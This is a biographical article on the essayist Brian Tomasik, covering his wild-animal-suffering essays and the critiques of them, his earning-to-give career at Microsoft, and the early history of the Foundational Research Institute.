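# Brian Tomasik: from Microsoft engineer to writer on suffering and co-founder of the Foundational Research Institute

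## Swarthmore, the first essays and the website, 2003 to 2009

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, above all that of wild animals and that which future technology might cause. He worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, then helped start the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied long-run suffering. Its successor has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) since 2020. Most people who know his ideas found them through his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, which he began as a student.

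His readers come largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Tomasik started from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the best balance of happiness over suffering. He later moved to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. People who hold such views worry a good deal about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth.

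### Nader, Singer and the insects

Almost everything on record about how Tomasik's views formed comes from Tomasik himself, either on his own sites or in *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in November 2012. He told the interviewer that social issues had not much interested him until late 2000, when he heard Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and Green Party presidential candidate, speak at a local college. Nader impressed on him how much suffering the world contains and how much educated young people in a powerful country could do about it. He began to work hard at school and ran activist clubs, including the environmental club, where he was president for three years. He expected to spend his life on ecological preservation, perhaps as a lawyer.

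Tomasik began writing about philosophy in 2003, when his 11th-grade English teacher assigned a 500-word journal entry each week, usually on a philosophical topic. He kept writing them after the course ended. He had no name for his outlook until spring 2005, when he heard the word "utilitarian", looked it up, and found that it described the weighing of happiness against suffering he had been doing for some years.

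That led him to Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian philosopher. Tomasik had believed that non-human animals could not consciously suffer, until Singer's essays changed his mind in May 2005. But Singer wrote mostly about farm animals. Tomasik recalls in *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* that Singer had touched on nature but did not pursue the subject. When asked about predation in 1973, Singer advised leaving wildlife alone because human interference would probably make things worse. In *Practical Ethics* he considered a dam that would flood a valley, asked whether wild animals' lives contain more pleasure than pain, and remarked that at this point calculating benefits becomes "almost absurd".

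Tomasik took up the question roughly where Singer had left it. In July 2005 he read Bernard Rollin's *Animal Rights & Human Morality*, which suggests that insects might be sentient, that is, able to feel. He spent several minutes working out how much suffering the world would contain if they were, and the spider's webs in his basement began to look horrible to him. A friend also influenced him when he wanted to know whether some shoes contained leather. She told him this was insane, since the chemicals used to make a shoe do far more harm to wild animals than a scrap of cowhide does to a cow.

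At first he still assumed, as most environmentalists and animal advocates do, that preserving habitat is good for the animals living in it. He wrote a letter supporting a habitat campaign by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and an 11-page paper on how policy could reduce human effects on wild animals.

Tomasik expressed this doubt in a letter to Singer on 17 October 2005, asking what would follow if insects turned out to be sentient. Many live for only a few days or weeks and then die in what he presumed was a painful way, so the net utility of their lives might be negative. He thought he might prefer not existing to living such a life. He asked whether a utilitarian would have to support, for instance, destroying the rainforest if insect lives are bad on balance, since this would remove insect habitat and prevent many painful lives.

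It is worth noticing how little the letter assumes. Tomasik was then still what he calls an ordinary utilitarian, who thought happiness important and its creation a moral priority. The rainforest question needs only the standard theory plus two empirical guesses, that insects feel and that their deaths are worse than their short lives are good. (Singer would credit him, many years later, with helping to bring the subject into animal ethics.)

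A footnote in a 2005 article by Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan, on how human diets change the number of animals alive, soon led Tomasik to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), Ng had already proposed a science of wild-animal welfare and argued that suffering predominates in nature because most species produce more offspring than can survive to maturity. In June 2006 Tomasik read *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the British philosopher David Pearce's manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. He describes it as perhaps one of the last straws, after which he believed that suffering in the wild far outweighed happiness on average.

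### Swarthmore

Tomasik was developing these ideas while an undergraduate at Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. On his résumé he lists his dates there as 2005 to 2009, with a major in computer science, a minor in mathematics and statistics, and High Honors. According to an older biography that Animawiki reproduces, he also studied economics and wrote a thesis on multitask feature selection, the problem of choosing which input variables to use when a program learns several related prediction tasks at once.

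Tomasik's student papers do not concern ethics. In 2008 he wrote a working paper for the OECD with Stephen Golub on the cost of international transport. In 2009 he wrote *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* alone, and a conference paper on the same problem with Paramveer Dhillon, Dean Foster and Lyle Ungar. He was first author of two more conference papers that year, one on combining data sources for music search and one on tagging products from their photographs. He wrote about morality in his spare time, including his first pieces, in 2005 and 2006, on choosing a career for how much it lets you donate.

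### The website

In summer 2005 Tomasik gathered his journal entries into one long document, sent it to a few friends, and kept adding to it for a year. In June 2006 he wrote to Pearce with questions about *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Pearce replied, "how can I encourage you to get a website?" and soon reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com for him. Tomasik learned HTML and converted his files, and Pearce and a technically minded friend, James Evans, hosted the site for free. Tomasik published there as Alan Dawrst, a pseudonym he later dropped. At least one academic book discusses his work under that name.

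In the history he gives on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik dates his turn away from ordinary utilitarianism to 2006, the year the site began, which made its domain name out of date almost immediately. Pearce's writing on suffering had resonated with him, and he had met another friend who felt that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of something like torture. He does not claim to have proof of this. He had changed how much weight he gave to things he already cared about.

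Tomasik ended up close to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters much more than adding happiness. He illustrates his version with a person who enjoys eighty extremely pleasant years and endures five seconds of torture. That person is well off over the whole lifetime, but Tomasik prefers to judge each moment of experience separately. He would give the five seconds of torture very high moral priority because the person is extremely badly off during them.

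In 2008, on a friend's recommendation, Tomasik changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He wanted the title to be honest, since he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism. The change was also tactical, because he thought "utilitarianism" was a dirty word in many circles, whereas almost everyone was in favour of reducing suffering.

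In September and October 2014 he moved the essays to WordPress and to the domain reducing-suffering.org. He again wanted broader appeal, and he had come to fear that naive utilitarianism makes people more Machiavellian. A more practical reason was that Google had mistaken utilitarian-essays.com for a business selling essays for students to plagiarise when he tried to advertise it.

WordPress turned Tomasik's straight quotation marks into curly ones, sometimes facing the wrong way, and in April 2018 an update to the plugin he used to prevent this took his sites down. He gave up on WordPress later that year, when a new default editor began rewriting his code. By mid-January 2019 he had mostly finished going back to pages written entirely by hand, which often loaded in less than half the time.

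His second site, briantomasik.com, holds material less directly related to suffering, including his résumé, pictures, code and miscellaneous articles. Neither site has advertisements or reader comments. In 2006 he considered running advertisements to raise money to donate, and he is glad he decided against it. He doesn't allow comments because he would feel rude not answering them.

By his own count, the essays drew a modest 145 or so unique page views a day by 2013, but he calls the site the best investment he has ever made, measured by altruistic return on effort. He revises it constantly, and the date of last update at the top of a page means only that he changed something, not that he reread the whole page. An essay there is therefore weak evidence of what he believed when he first posted it. The June 2006 version of the journal collection is better evidence for the early period. He has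 put it online as a snapshot of his outlook at nineteen, with a warning that he no longer agrees with all of it.

### "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering"

The best known of the essays grew out of a mathematical analysis that Tomasik wrote in summer 2006 and now calls long and overly complicated. He wanted to work out whether various environmental policies raise or lower wild-animal suffering, meaning the suffering of animals in nature from hunger, disease, parasites, predation and early death. Some of that material went into a 2007 essay, and a reworked version appeared in July 2009 as *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. The journal *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* published the essay under his real name in November 2015.

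Tomasik begins the essay by pointing out that animal advocates concentrate on farms and laboratories, though wild animals are far more numerous. He puts the number of insects in the world at 10^18, with a similar number of copepods, tiny crustaceans, in the oceans. He told 80,000 Hours that about 24 billion livestock are alive at any moment, which would mean some 40 million insects for every farm animal.

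Nobody knows whether insects feel anything. Tomasik handles this uncertainty with expected value, the probability that something is true multiplied by the amount at stake. Even if the chance that insects are sentient is one in a thousand, the expected number of sentient insects is about forty thousand times the number of livestock. He acknowledges that the argument is weaker if the intensity of feeling depends on brain size.

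A lioness takes five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. Birds with salmonellosis may sicken over one to three days, shivering and losing weight. Mice that researchers exposed to a cat for five minutes still had memory problems weeks later. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, adds an evolutionary argument about death. Natural selection should put some limit on misery during life, because a traumatised animal functions badly. Once death is inevitable, that limit disappears, since nothing the animal feels can then affect how many offspring it leaves.

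The argument rests mainly on the arithmetic of reproduction. A starling lays four to six eggs in a season, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000, and a scallop two million. In a stable population, an average of one offspring survives to replace each parent. So if a female cod produces a million young in her lifetime, on average two reach maturity and the other 999,998 die first. Most small animals breed this way, which biologists have traditionally called r-selection.

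The typical animal therefore dies within days or weeks of birth. Such a short life leaves little room for pleasures that might make up for a painful death, so Tomasik infers that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's online text of *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), he exempts animals that live longer than about three years from this pessimism. His argument does not require every wild life to be bad, because he holds that nearly all the expected happiness and suffering belongs to creatures with very short lives.

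If most of those young die as eggs or larvae that cannot feel, the arithmetic is not evidence of suffering. Tomasik draws on a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, whose experts judged that fish and amphibians need protection once they can feed independently. Young striped bass hunt plankton a few days after hatching. Skink embryos that sense a predator can hatch in seconds and sprint about 40 centimetres. He concludes that a good share of the short-lived young may be conscious when they die, but this evidence does not establish how large that share is.

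The essay also cites Ng's 1995 theorem that, under certain assumptions about the costs of enjoyment and suffering, evolution produces more total suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng himself showed that the theorem contains a mathematical error and that the conclusion needs a stronger starting premise. This weakened the essay's formal support but did not affect its informal argument from short lives and painful deaths. Tomasik added a note about the error to the online text, saying he had not looked into the matter in depth. The journal version still contains the uncorrected theorem.

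Tomasik explains why wild animals might not kill themselves even if their lives are bad. He says that most of them do not understand death and have no painless way to bring it about, and that they have evolved a will to live that is partly separate from how they feel. He notes that battery hens do not kill themselves either, though he considers their lives miserable.

The essay's recommendations are more cautious than its reputation suggests. Singer had argued that humans would only make matters worse. Tomasik replies that few past interventions aimed to improve wild animals' welfare, and that humans already alter ecosystems through farming, building and pesticides, whether or not they mean to help. He says preventing animals from existing may in many cases be the most humane option, but he warns against quick fixes and against antagonizing people who love wilderness. He calls for research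 into which animals are sentient, what they feel from day to day and how the balance differs between species and ecosystems. He also calls for advocacy, starting with philosophers, animal activists, transhumanists and scientists, who he thinks will be the most receptive.

Tomasik wants his advocacy to lead later generations to care about wild animals before they have the power to create many more. He thinks the suffering in nature today is small compared with what those generations could cause by making Mars habitable, seeding other planets with life, or running computer simulations detailed enough for the animals in them to feel.

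The idea spread slowly at first. In early 2008 the Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta wrote to Tomasik about a different essay, agreed that wild animals mattered, and told friends in Spain and Latin America about the subject. In 2010 Tomasik started a Facebook group, through which he later met his future collaborators Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor.

### Can anyone show the balance?

Michael Plant published a long reply, *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case for Wild Animal Suffering*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He argues that nobody can show whether wild animals experience more happiness or suffering overall.

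Plant considers a zebra that lives for 25 years and takes six minutes to die. For the death to outweigh a mildly pleasant life, each minute of dying would have to be about 2,190,000 times as bad as the average minute of living is good, which Plant finds hard to believe. He adds that Tomasik counts the prey's pain but overlooks the lion's pleasure. He also objects to the essay's move from zebras to insects, whose suffering is harder to credit. And if two people weigh a zebra's pleasures and pains differently, Plant sees no way to find out who is right, whereas two jugs of water can be measured.

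In his reply on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik corrects the zebra's lifespan to about nine years. That would lower the ratio to roughly 790,000, though he concedes that this makes little difference to Plant's case. He finds it "viscerally obvious" that a minute of being eaten alive outweighs millions of minutes of mild happiness. Other people find the opposite just as obvious, and he thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to decide between the two views.

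Tomasik also holds that there is no fact of the matter about how intense an experience is or how pleasures compare with pains. He compares asking whether a life contains more suffering than happiness to asking whether Alice is a better employee than Barbara. The answer depends on which measure one chooses, such as finished projects, revenue or praise from colleagues. By his own values, nature very clearly contains more suffering than happiness. He does not know whether most people would agree after learning all the relevant science, but he finds it plausible.

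Plant replied that this undermines the original essay, because if no fact settles how pleasure compares with pain, it is unclear what it could mean to say that nature contains more of one than the other. This seems right as a criticism of how the essay reads. Someone who reads in a journal abstract that "suffering plausibly dominates happiness in nature" will take it as a finding about animals. On Tomasik's reply, the claim also depends on a particular set of moral weights, and he grants that his usual phrasing is a crude shorthand for this. The exchange does not change the facts about early death or weaken the case for research, but it does show that biology alone cannot settle whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature.

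### The quarrel over habitat

Plant also observed that the net balance matters mainly to someone who wants to destroy ecosystems, since anyone can favour relieving particular miseries without calculating the total. The idea of destroying ecosystems is the part of Tomasik's thinking that has drawn the most attention. Les Cahiers antispécistes (2018), a French journal of animal ethics, calls him the master promoter of eliminating wild animal life. The label is too simple, given how much of the 2009 essay is about research and persuasion, but he has argued for reducing animal populations in other writings, and the letter to Singer already contained the reasoning for it.

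The philosopher Kyle Johannsen accepts much of the biology behind Tomasik's view, but argues in *To Assist or Not to Assist?* (2020) that intentionally destroying habitat is wrong because negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, are more stringent than positive duties to help. Preventing miserable lives is good, but clearing a forest also kills the animals already living there, and Johannsen thinks that those that have reached maturity probably have lives worth living. His objection therefore holds even if Tomasik is right about the overall balance of suffering and happiness.

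Johannsen is a moderate about such duties, and allows killing when it is necessary to prevent a far greater harm. In *Two Challenges to Johannsen on Habitat Destruction* (2022), Bob Fischer objected that the harm prevented might be great enough to meet this standard, because an astronomical number of short-lived animals will be born in the future. Johannsen concedes in *Defending Wild Animal Ethics* that it might be, but relies on the requirement that the killing also be necessary.

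Johannsen thinks it would be better to use gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, to dull the distress of pain in young animals during their first weeks, when most of them die. Laboratories have already produced mice with reduced suffering. The animals' pain would then be too mild to justify killing anyone to prevent it, just as preventing ten billion headaches would not justify killing anyone. Nobody has used gene drives for this purpose, and Tomasik told Plant that he is sceptical of deploying them on a large scale. He mentioned humane insecticides as another option, since they could make enormous numbers of deaths less painful without much changing the number of insects, but he was unsure how feasible they would be.

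## Earning to give and the Microsoft years, 2005 to 2013

Tomasik went to work at Microsoft to "earn to give", the effective altruist term for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Until 2005 he had assumed he would have to become an activist or a policy analyst, although he preferred mathematics.

He traces the change of plan to a high-school club, Youth Ending Hunger, which sold pizza after school to raise money. A sale raised about $150 and took five to seven hours of the members' combined time. One friend's father earned perhaps $100 an hour, and Tomasik often wondered why they didn't ask him to donate an hour and a half of his pay instead. In December 2004 he heard that a friend had quit a company for being "evil", and he began to think about who takes a job when someone leaves it. The following summer he read Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which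 argues that people in rich countries should give far more to people in desperate need. He also came across an optimistic estimate that $500 spent on HIV prevention could save a life. By autumn he was researching high-paying careers.

### Why a donation might do more than a job

Tomasik argued for earning to give in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006), on the website he had just started. He last revised the essay substantially in November 2019, and it now includes salary figures from 2014.

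Suppose Alice and ten other people apply to be campaign coordinator at an advocacy group. Alice gets the job and feels good about her work. If she had not applied, the group would have hired one of the others, who would have done good work too, so Alice's impact is only how much better she does the job than that person would have. This is the idea of replaceability, that if you decline a job, someone else will often do it.

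The runner-up may find a post at another charity. Tomasik therefore imagines a sector in which all charities rank applicants in the same order and can afford a fixed number of staff. When Alice joins, the weakest person who would otherwise have had a charity job goes without one, and Alice's contribution is the difference between her and that person. He thinks her real contribution is probably smaller, because someone more capable may leave instead, and a talented Alice may command a salary that leaves less money for hiring others.

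An extra applicant can also push wages down a little, which lets charities hire a little more. In the textbook model of a labour market, one extra applicant adds d/(d + s) of a job. Here d is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which hiring rises when wages fall by one per cent) and s is the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls for the same wage cut). If s is four times d, the applicant adds a fifth of a job and takes the other four-fifths from other workers. Tomasik expects supply to be quite elastic for charity jobs that nearly anyone could do, and less elastic for some others.

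Donations are harder to replace. If Alice turns down a job at a bank, someone else takes the job and the salary but probably gives little of it away, since few people give much. Charities therefore lose most of what Alice would have donated. Working for a charity would create part of a new charity job at best, while her donations might create several. In Tomasik's list of American salaries from around 2014, an administrative assistant at the animal-rights group PETA earned about $25,000 and a campaign project manager at Oxfam $47,000.

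Earning money also keeps options open. A person who changes her mind about ethics can redirect her savings more easily than ten years of specialised experience. Tomasik adds that charities would love to hire former McKinsey consultants, while McKinsey may be wary of a former animal activist. Savings can also fund a new nonprofit before it has donors, or independent work without donors to satisfy.

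The bank may do harm, but replaceability seems to weaken this objection, because some of that harm would happen whoever took the job. Tomasik partly accepts this, but he thinks enough of the harm would still be due to the person who takes the job that one should avoid the worst industries. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2014), later gave the argument an academic form and considered two objections to funding charity through a morally controversial career, one from harm and one from integrity. Replaceability does little to answer the objection from integrity, which concerns what a person takes part in as well as the difference their participation makes.

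### 360,000 cases of blindness

*Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive* (Tomasik, 2007), an article in the Swarthmore student newspaper, *The Phoenix*, of 20 September 2007, is the best record of the early argument. It already contains the point about replaceability. Tomasik suggests that a frugal consultant or corporate lawyer might have $175,000 a year left after tax and living costs, enough for Oxfam to hire two or three extra policy researchers.

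He then gives an example using the Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that said it could prevent one case of blindness for $25. Someone who can spare an average of $200,000 a year over a 45-year career can donate $9 million, which at $25 each would prevent 360,000 cases. Someone at a nonprofit who can spare $30,000 a year can donate $1.35 million, which would prevent 54,000.

The calculation leaves out inflation, investment returns and whether it is better to give early or late. It also assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first, which Tomasik defends by arguing that donors can always move to another cost-effective cause. He infers from this that donors who invest before giving should, other things equal, accept more market risk in return for higher expected returns.

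More importantly, the sum counts only donations and leaves out the value of the nonprofit employee's 45 years of work. Tomasik presents the result as the benefit that any other career plan would have to beat. On these figures, the nonprofit work would have to do as much good as preventing 306,000 cases of blindness.

In comments dated 18 March 2014, Tomasik withdrew some of this. He no longer believed the $25 figure, which came from the foundation itself and seemed too low, and he noted that the charity evaluator GiveWell had not named the foundation a top pick. He had also become less sure that jobs are as replaceable as he had suggested. He still thought that people considering low-level nonprofit jobs should probably earn to give instead if they could make a lot of money in a harmless industry.

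The price per case matters less than whether the charity could have hired someone else nearly as good. At $250 a case, the totals would fall to 36,000 and 5,400, and the high earner would still be ahead by the same ratio of almost seven to one. But if the charity could not have hired such a person, the employee's work should be counted too, and it might be worth more than the difference in donations.

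### Bob and Chris

Donors can also overrate their effect. In the later text of the essay, Tomasik imagines that a donor pays for Organisation X to hire a research analyst, Bob, for $40,000. Bob would otherwise have worked for $30,000 at Organisation Y and produced 1.0 unit of value there. He is 1.3 times as effective at X. Y replaces him with Chris, who produces 0.6 units and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.

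The $40,000 donation raises Bob's output from 1.0 to 1.3 units and Chris's from zero to 0.6, a total gain of 0.9. Each added unit therefore costs about $44,000, rather than the $31,000 the donor would calculate by crediting the donation with all 1.3 of Bob's units.

The result depends heavily on how well Chris could replace Bob. The donation would buy only 0.3 if Y could find nobody to replace Bob, and the full 1.3 if Chris were as good as Bob. So when charity workers are easy to replace, taking a charity job is less valuable and funding one is more valuable.

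Staff who would otherwise have been donors cost even more. Tomasik gives the example of the animal activist Nick Cooney, who he supposes could earn over $100,000 in business and give $75,000 of it to animal groups. If Cooney instead works for such a group on a $25,000 salary, he effectively costs the movement $100,000, because it also loses the $75,000 he would have donated.

### When not to earn to give

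Tomasik does not recommend this career to everyone. Some charity leaders are many times more influential than their peers, and some academics may be 3, 5 or 20 times more productive than their colleagues. He thinks people with such talent should use it directly. Paying others to do the work also has drawbacks, since the donor must find them, trust them and keep track of what they do. A new or fringe cause may have nobody to hire, in which case the founder has to do the work. High earners may also pick up expensive habits from their colleagues and stop giving.

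He also considers whether knowledge is scarcer than money. Salaries in business and in charities may differ by a factor of 3, 5 or 15, but he thinks the cost-effectiveness of donations can differ by a factor of 20, 50 or 100. Someone who discovers a much better cause through research could do more good than someone who earns more and donates to an average one.

Replaceability does not always hold. Where it fails, a job's direct effects may be large, and Tomasik warns that in some industries they could cancel much of the good done by the donations. He names military companies, software and hardware companies that help speed up AI, and others that speed up risky technologies. His own job was to apply machine learning to a search engine. In advice to students, he calls the long-run effect of software work ambiguous, because better software also brings artificial general intelligence (machines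 with broadly human abilities) closer.

Tomasik's general rule is that altruists should provide whatever is in short supply. They should earn money or persuade others to give when good charities lack funds, and build charities when there is money but nothing good to fund. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, expected effective altruists to be short of people more than of money in the long run, which would count against earning to give. In 2015 Tomasik was not sure he agreed, because most of the organisations he supported were still short of money. But since one earner can fund several people, he thought most altruists should do something other than earn.

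### Who thought of it first

On his résumé Tomasik counts himself among the earliest effective altruists to make the case for earning to give. That is accurate, but he did not invent the idea, although he often gets the credit for it.

Earning in order to give is centuries old. *Earning to give*, by 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told people in the 18th century to gain, save and give all they could. *History of Earning to Give III*, by Jeff Kaufman (2013), reports that Wesley lived on £28 a year from 1731 until he died in 1791, while his income rose from £30 to £1,400. His rule is about how to use money, though, and doesn't address whether a would-be charity worker should go into business instead.

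Kaufman, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, had begun looking for the idea's origins a year earlier. In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), he wrote that the oldest statement he could find was Tomasik's essay, and asked whether he had missed an earlier one. A reader sent him a passage from *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) by the philosopher Peter Unger. Unger imagines a law professor who could join a corporate firm, earn far more, and donate most of it to save children's lives. He thinks it seriously wrong for many such professors to stay in their jobs. The passage describes earning to give ten years before Tomasik's essay.

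Kaufman's *History of Earning to Give II* (2013) reproduces a letter that a recent graduate sent to Peter Singer in about 1998. The graduate lived on about $20 a month in Berkeley and volunteered for Food First, a charity working on world hunger. He asked whether there was "greater utility in labor or capital", and whether he should work for the bank Chase Manhattan if a small part of a six-figure salary there could pay someone to replace him. Singer said yes, provided the graduate was strong enough not to become like his colleagues.

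Kaufman concluded that neither man had raised replaceability and that Tomasik's essay was the first place he had found it. The letter does mention the graduate's work being "replaced by someone else's", but the graduate means a substitute paid for by his donation, whereas replaceability is the idea that the charity might have filled the post anyway. Kaufman therefore read the letter correctly, but an older essay contradicts his conclusion about Tomasik.

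That essay is Gordon Irlam's *Making a difference* (2004), which gives 13 January 2004 as the date of its last update. Irlam, a software engineer, points out that someone who becomes a youth counsellor displaces the next-best candidate, who takes another job and displaces somebody else, and so on. He writes the effect of accepting job A as a chain:

g(you in A) − g(person 2 in A) + g(person 2 in B) − g(person 3 in B) + …

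Here g is the good that a given person does in a given job. If each displaced candidate does about as much good in their second-choice job as in their first, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good you do in A minus the good that the last person to get into the field would have done in the last job. Tomasik's essay, published two years later, uses essentially the same model, in which the charity loses its weakest recruit.

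Irlam also recommends earning to give. He says people with skills that employers value but that do little directly for the causes they care about should take a well-paid, morally neutral job and donate much of the pay. He compares working for Médecins Sans Frontières with donating to it. If the charity has more qualified doctors than posts, another applicant changes little, but a large donation pays for staff it could not otherwise afford.

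Irlam's date is eleven months before Tomasik says he began thinking about replaceability. Tomasik says he came up with the argument by himself, and he doesn't mention Irlam in his history of the idea. But he told Kaufman that he got it partly from Jack Norris, a co-founder of the charity Vegan Outreach, who wrote in 2004 that people in ordinary jobs could help animals greatly by funding the movement. Tomasik's contribution was to develop the case at length for activists, including its economics and exceptions, and to publish it where the founders of effective altruism would find it.

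Tomasik has a better claim to the name "earning to give". 80,000 Hours, which began popularising the idea in 2011, at first called it "professional philanthropy". In *Professional Philanthropy*, posted on 15 August 2012, Kaufman complained that people took the term to mean being rich already and giving money away full-time, and he asked for a better name. On a mailing list Tomasik proposed "Earning to Give" or "Earning to Donate", and within four days the group had settled on "earning to give". Kaufman's posts confirm this independently. Tomasik says that Niel Bowerman separately came up with "earn to donate".

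### Four years at Bing

Tomasik considered several lucrative careers in college and spent the summer of 2007 as an actuarial intern at the consulting firm Watson Wyatt. He chose software because it paid well from the start, required no further degree and might lead to a start-up. He had also considered a doctorate in machine learning but gave up the idea in summer 2008, after at least five people who knew the field advised against it. He says that within three years of starting, Microsoft had promoted him to the level at which it usually hired people with doctorates.

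By his own account, Tomasik joined the Core Ranking team of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in 2009. The team worked on the algorithms that choose and order the pages in the main list of results, the "ten blue links". According to his résumé, he built three of Bing's production ranking algorithms from end to end, combining techniques from the rest of the team. Each took several months of experiments, debugging and checks. He says these rankers served more than five billion searches a month on Bing and Yahoo. He also lists six sets of ranking techniques that he helped to ship as the informal leader of small teams, and a large improvement in results for a group of searches that need fresh information.

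Tomasik enjoyed the job. He told 80,000 Hours that it was like being a scientist without the messy lab work, and he walked on a treadmill in his office for a few hours a day. Another effective altruist had given up earning to give partly because he couldn't stay passionate about business or socialise with colleagues who did not share his values, but Tomasik had neither problem and found that arguing about philosophy turned coworkers into friends.

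### Where the money went

Microsoft matched its employees' donations to tax-deductible charities dollar for dollar, up to $12,000 a year. Tomasik told 80,000 Hours in 2012 that he used the full match each year, giving to Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets, and The Humane League, whose work included paying for advertisements promoting vegetarianism. He divided what was left after tax and living costs between a donor-advised fund, which gives an immediate tax deduction and lets the donor choose the charities later, and personal savings in stocks, meant for projects that might not qualify as charities.

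He estimated that a dollar spent on The Humane League's advertisements prevented about 120 days of suffering on factory farms. At that rate, $12,000 would prevent nearly 4,000 years of suffering, though the estimate depended heavily on guesses about how people respond to advertisements. He gave mainly in the hope that people who came to care about farm animals would go on to care about wild animals, and he planned to switch his donations once a group devoted to wild animals existed. One candidate was Animal Ethics, a new nonprofit that he intended to support in 2013.

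According to his résumé, Tomasik has donated about $200,000 in total since 2009, the same amount that the imaginary high earner in his student article gave away every year. The comparison is a little unfair, since he stayed at Microsoft for only four years and saved part of his pay. The total also covers years after he left, and he doesn't say whether it includes Microsoft's matching donations.

Tomasik also gave his time, and says that in the summer of 2012 he advised the founders of Effective Animal Activism and helped with its website and first hiring. Eitan Fischer founded the group that year as a division of 80,000 Hours to tell donors which animal charities do the most good. According to its own history, the group hired its first executive director, Jon Bockman, in 2013, merged with his charity and took its present name, Animal Charity Evaluators. By its own count, it has since influenced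 more than $26 million in donations.

The organisation's history credits Fischer with founding it and does not mention Tomasik. Tomasik's donations are better documented. According to the *Timeline of Animal Charity Evaluators*, the group's own list of donors put him and Patrick Brinich-Langlois at the top for 2012 to 2013. On his résumé, Tomasik says he was also a formal board member. He gives a single span, 2012 to 2015, for both advising the group and serving on its board, so it is unclear when he joined the board.

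### Leaving Microsoft

Tomasik left Microsoft in 2013 to return to research on altruism full-time, and helped start the Foundational Research Institute the same year. He says he left because he had too many topics to study before he could work out how to do good with his donations, and because people had repeatedly told him that his thinking and writing were good enough for him to consider doing them directly, as his comparative advantage.

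Both reasons fit the exceptions his essay makes for people who lack knowledge more than money and for people with an unusual talent. He kept revising the essay after he left, so he may have written parts of it with his own case in mind. But the 2007 article already allowed for exceptional talent, and he says he never expected to earn indefinitely. Software's high starting pay appealed to him partly because he might work for a few years and then "retire" to write independently.

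## Founding the Foundational Research Institute, 2013 to 2016

When Tomasik left Microsoft in October 2013, the Foundational Research Institute was about three months old and had no paid staff or budget. A few years earlier, he and Oscar Horta had both been interested in starting an organisation for wild animals, but Tomasik didn't have the time, and Horta began work on it with other friends.

### From a Facebook group to an institute

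Tomasik's Facebook group on wild animals, at first called "Most of the world's animal suffering occurs in the wild", gained about 70 members within weeks in 2010. Then the discussion died down, and the group lost most of its members when Facebook changed its format. In March 2012 a friend found the group and wanted to revive it. It reached 100 members in a few months, and the members voted to rename it "Reducing wild-animal suffering". Tomasik got to know Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor through the group.

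On 11 July 2013 Tomasik began a Facebook poll to choose a name for a new organisation that would research future suffering. *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a page on Timelines that Issa Rice began, dates the founding to the same month, the registration of the domain foundational-research.org to 30 August, and Tomasik's departure from Microsoft to October. The founding month comes from FRI itself, but the poll and the domain record fit it well. The Internet Archive first saved a copy of the website on 21 April 2014.

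It is unclear who all the founders were. Tomasik writes on his résumé that he co-founded FRI, and in a shorter biography that he "helped to start" it. EA Forum's wiki entry *Brian Tomasik* also calls him a co-founder. But on its *Team* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk credits only Jonas Vollmer, its former co-executive director, with co-founding it in 2013. It lists Tomasik as an adviser and does not mention his part in the founding. The omission probably means little, since his entry is only a few sentences long and he had run the naming poll. Mannino may also have been a founder. Parmenides Foundation's short biography *Adriano Mannino* says he co-founded and led three non-profits, one of them in AI safety, but does not name FRI.

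### GBS Switzerland and the money

FRI depended on a group of Swiss organisations whose names changed as it grew. The oldest was GBS Switzerland, a Basel association and the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. The foundation's *Effective Altruism* announces a project on effective altruism that it ran with GBS Switzerland. A second Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier, so it received some large early donations and employed some of the staff.

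GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in November 2015, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. EAF publishes accounts in its own name only from 2015 onwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk later explained that it had originally chosen the EAF name, in German *Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus*, to coordinate the effective altruism community. FRI's partner in 2013 and 2014 was GBS Switzerland, although people often describe FRI as having begun as an EAF project. By November 2016 FRI was an EAF project, and the first version of a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (2016) calls it a research group affiliated with the Swiss and German foundation.

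The boundary between FRI and GBS Switzerland was not very clear. GBS Switzerland reported that it conducted research "in collaboration with" FRI. The foundation's records list *Crucial Considerations*, a blog whose domain dates from November 2014, as a GBS Switzerland project, while Rice's timeline lists it as one of FRI's blogs.

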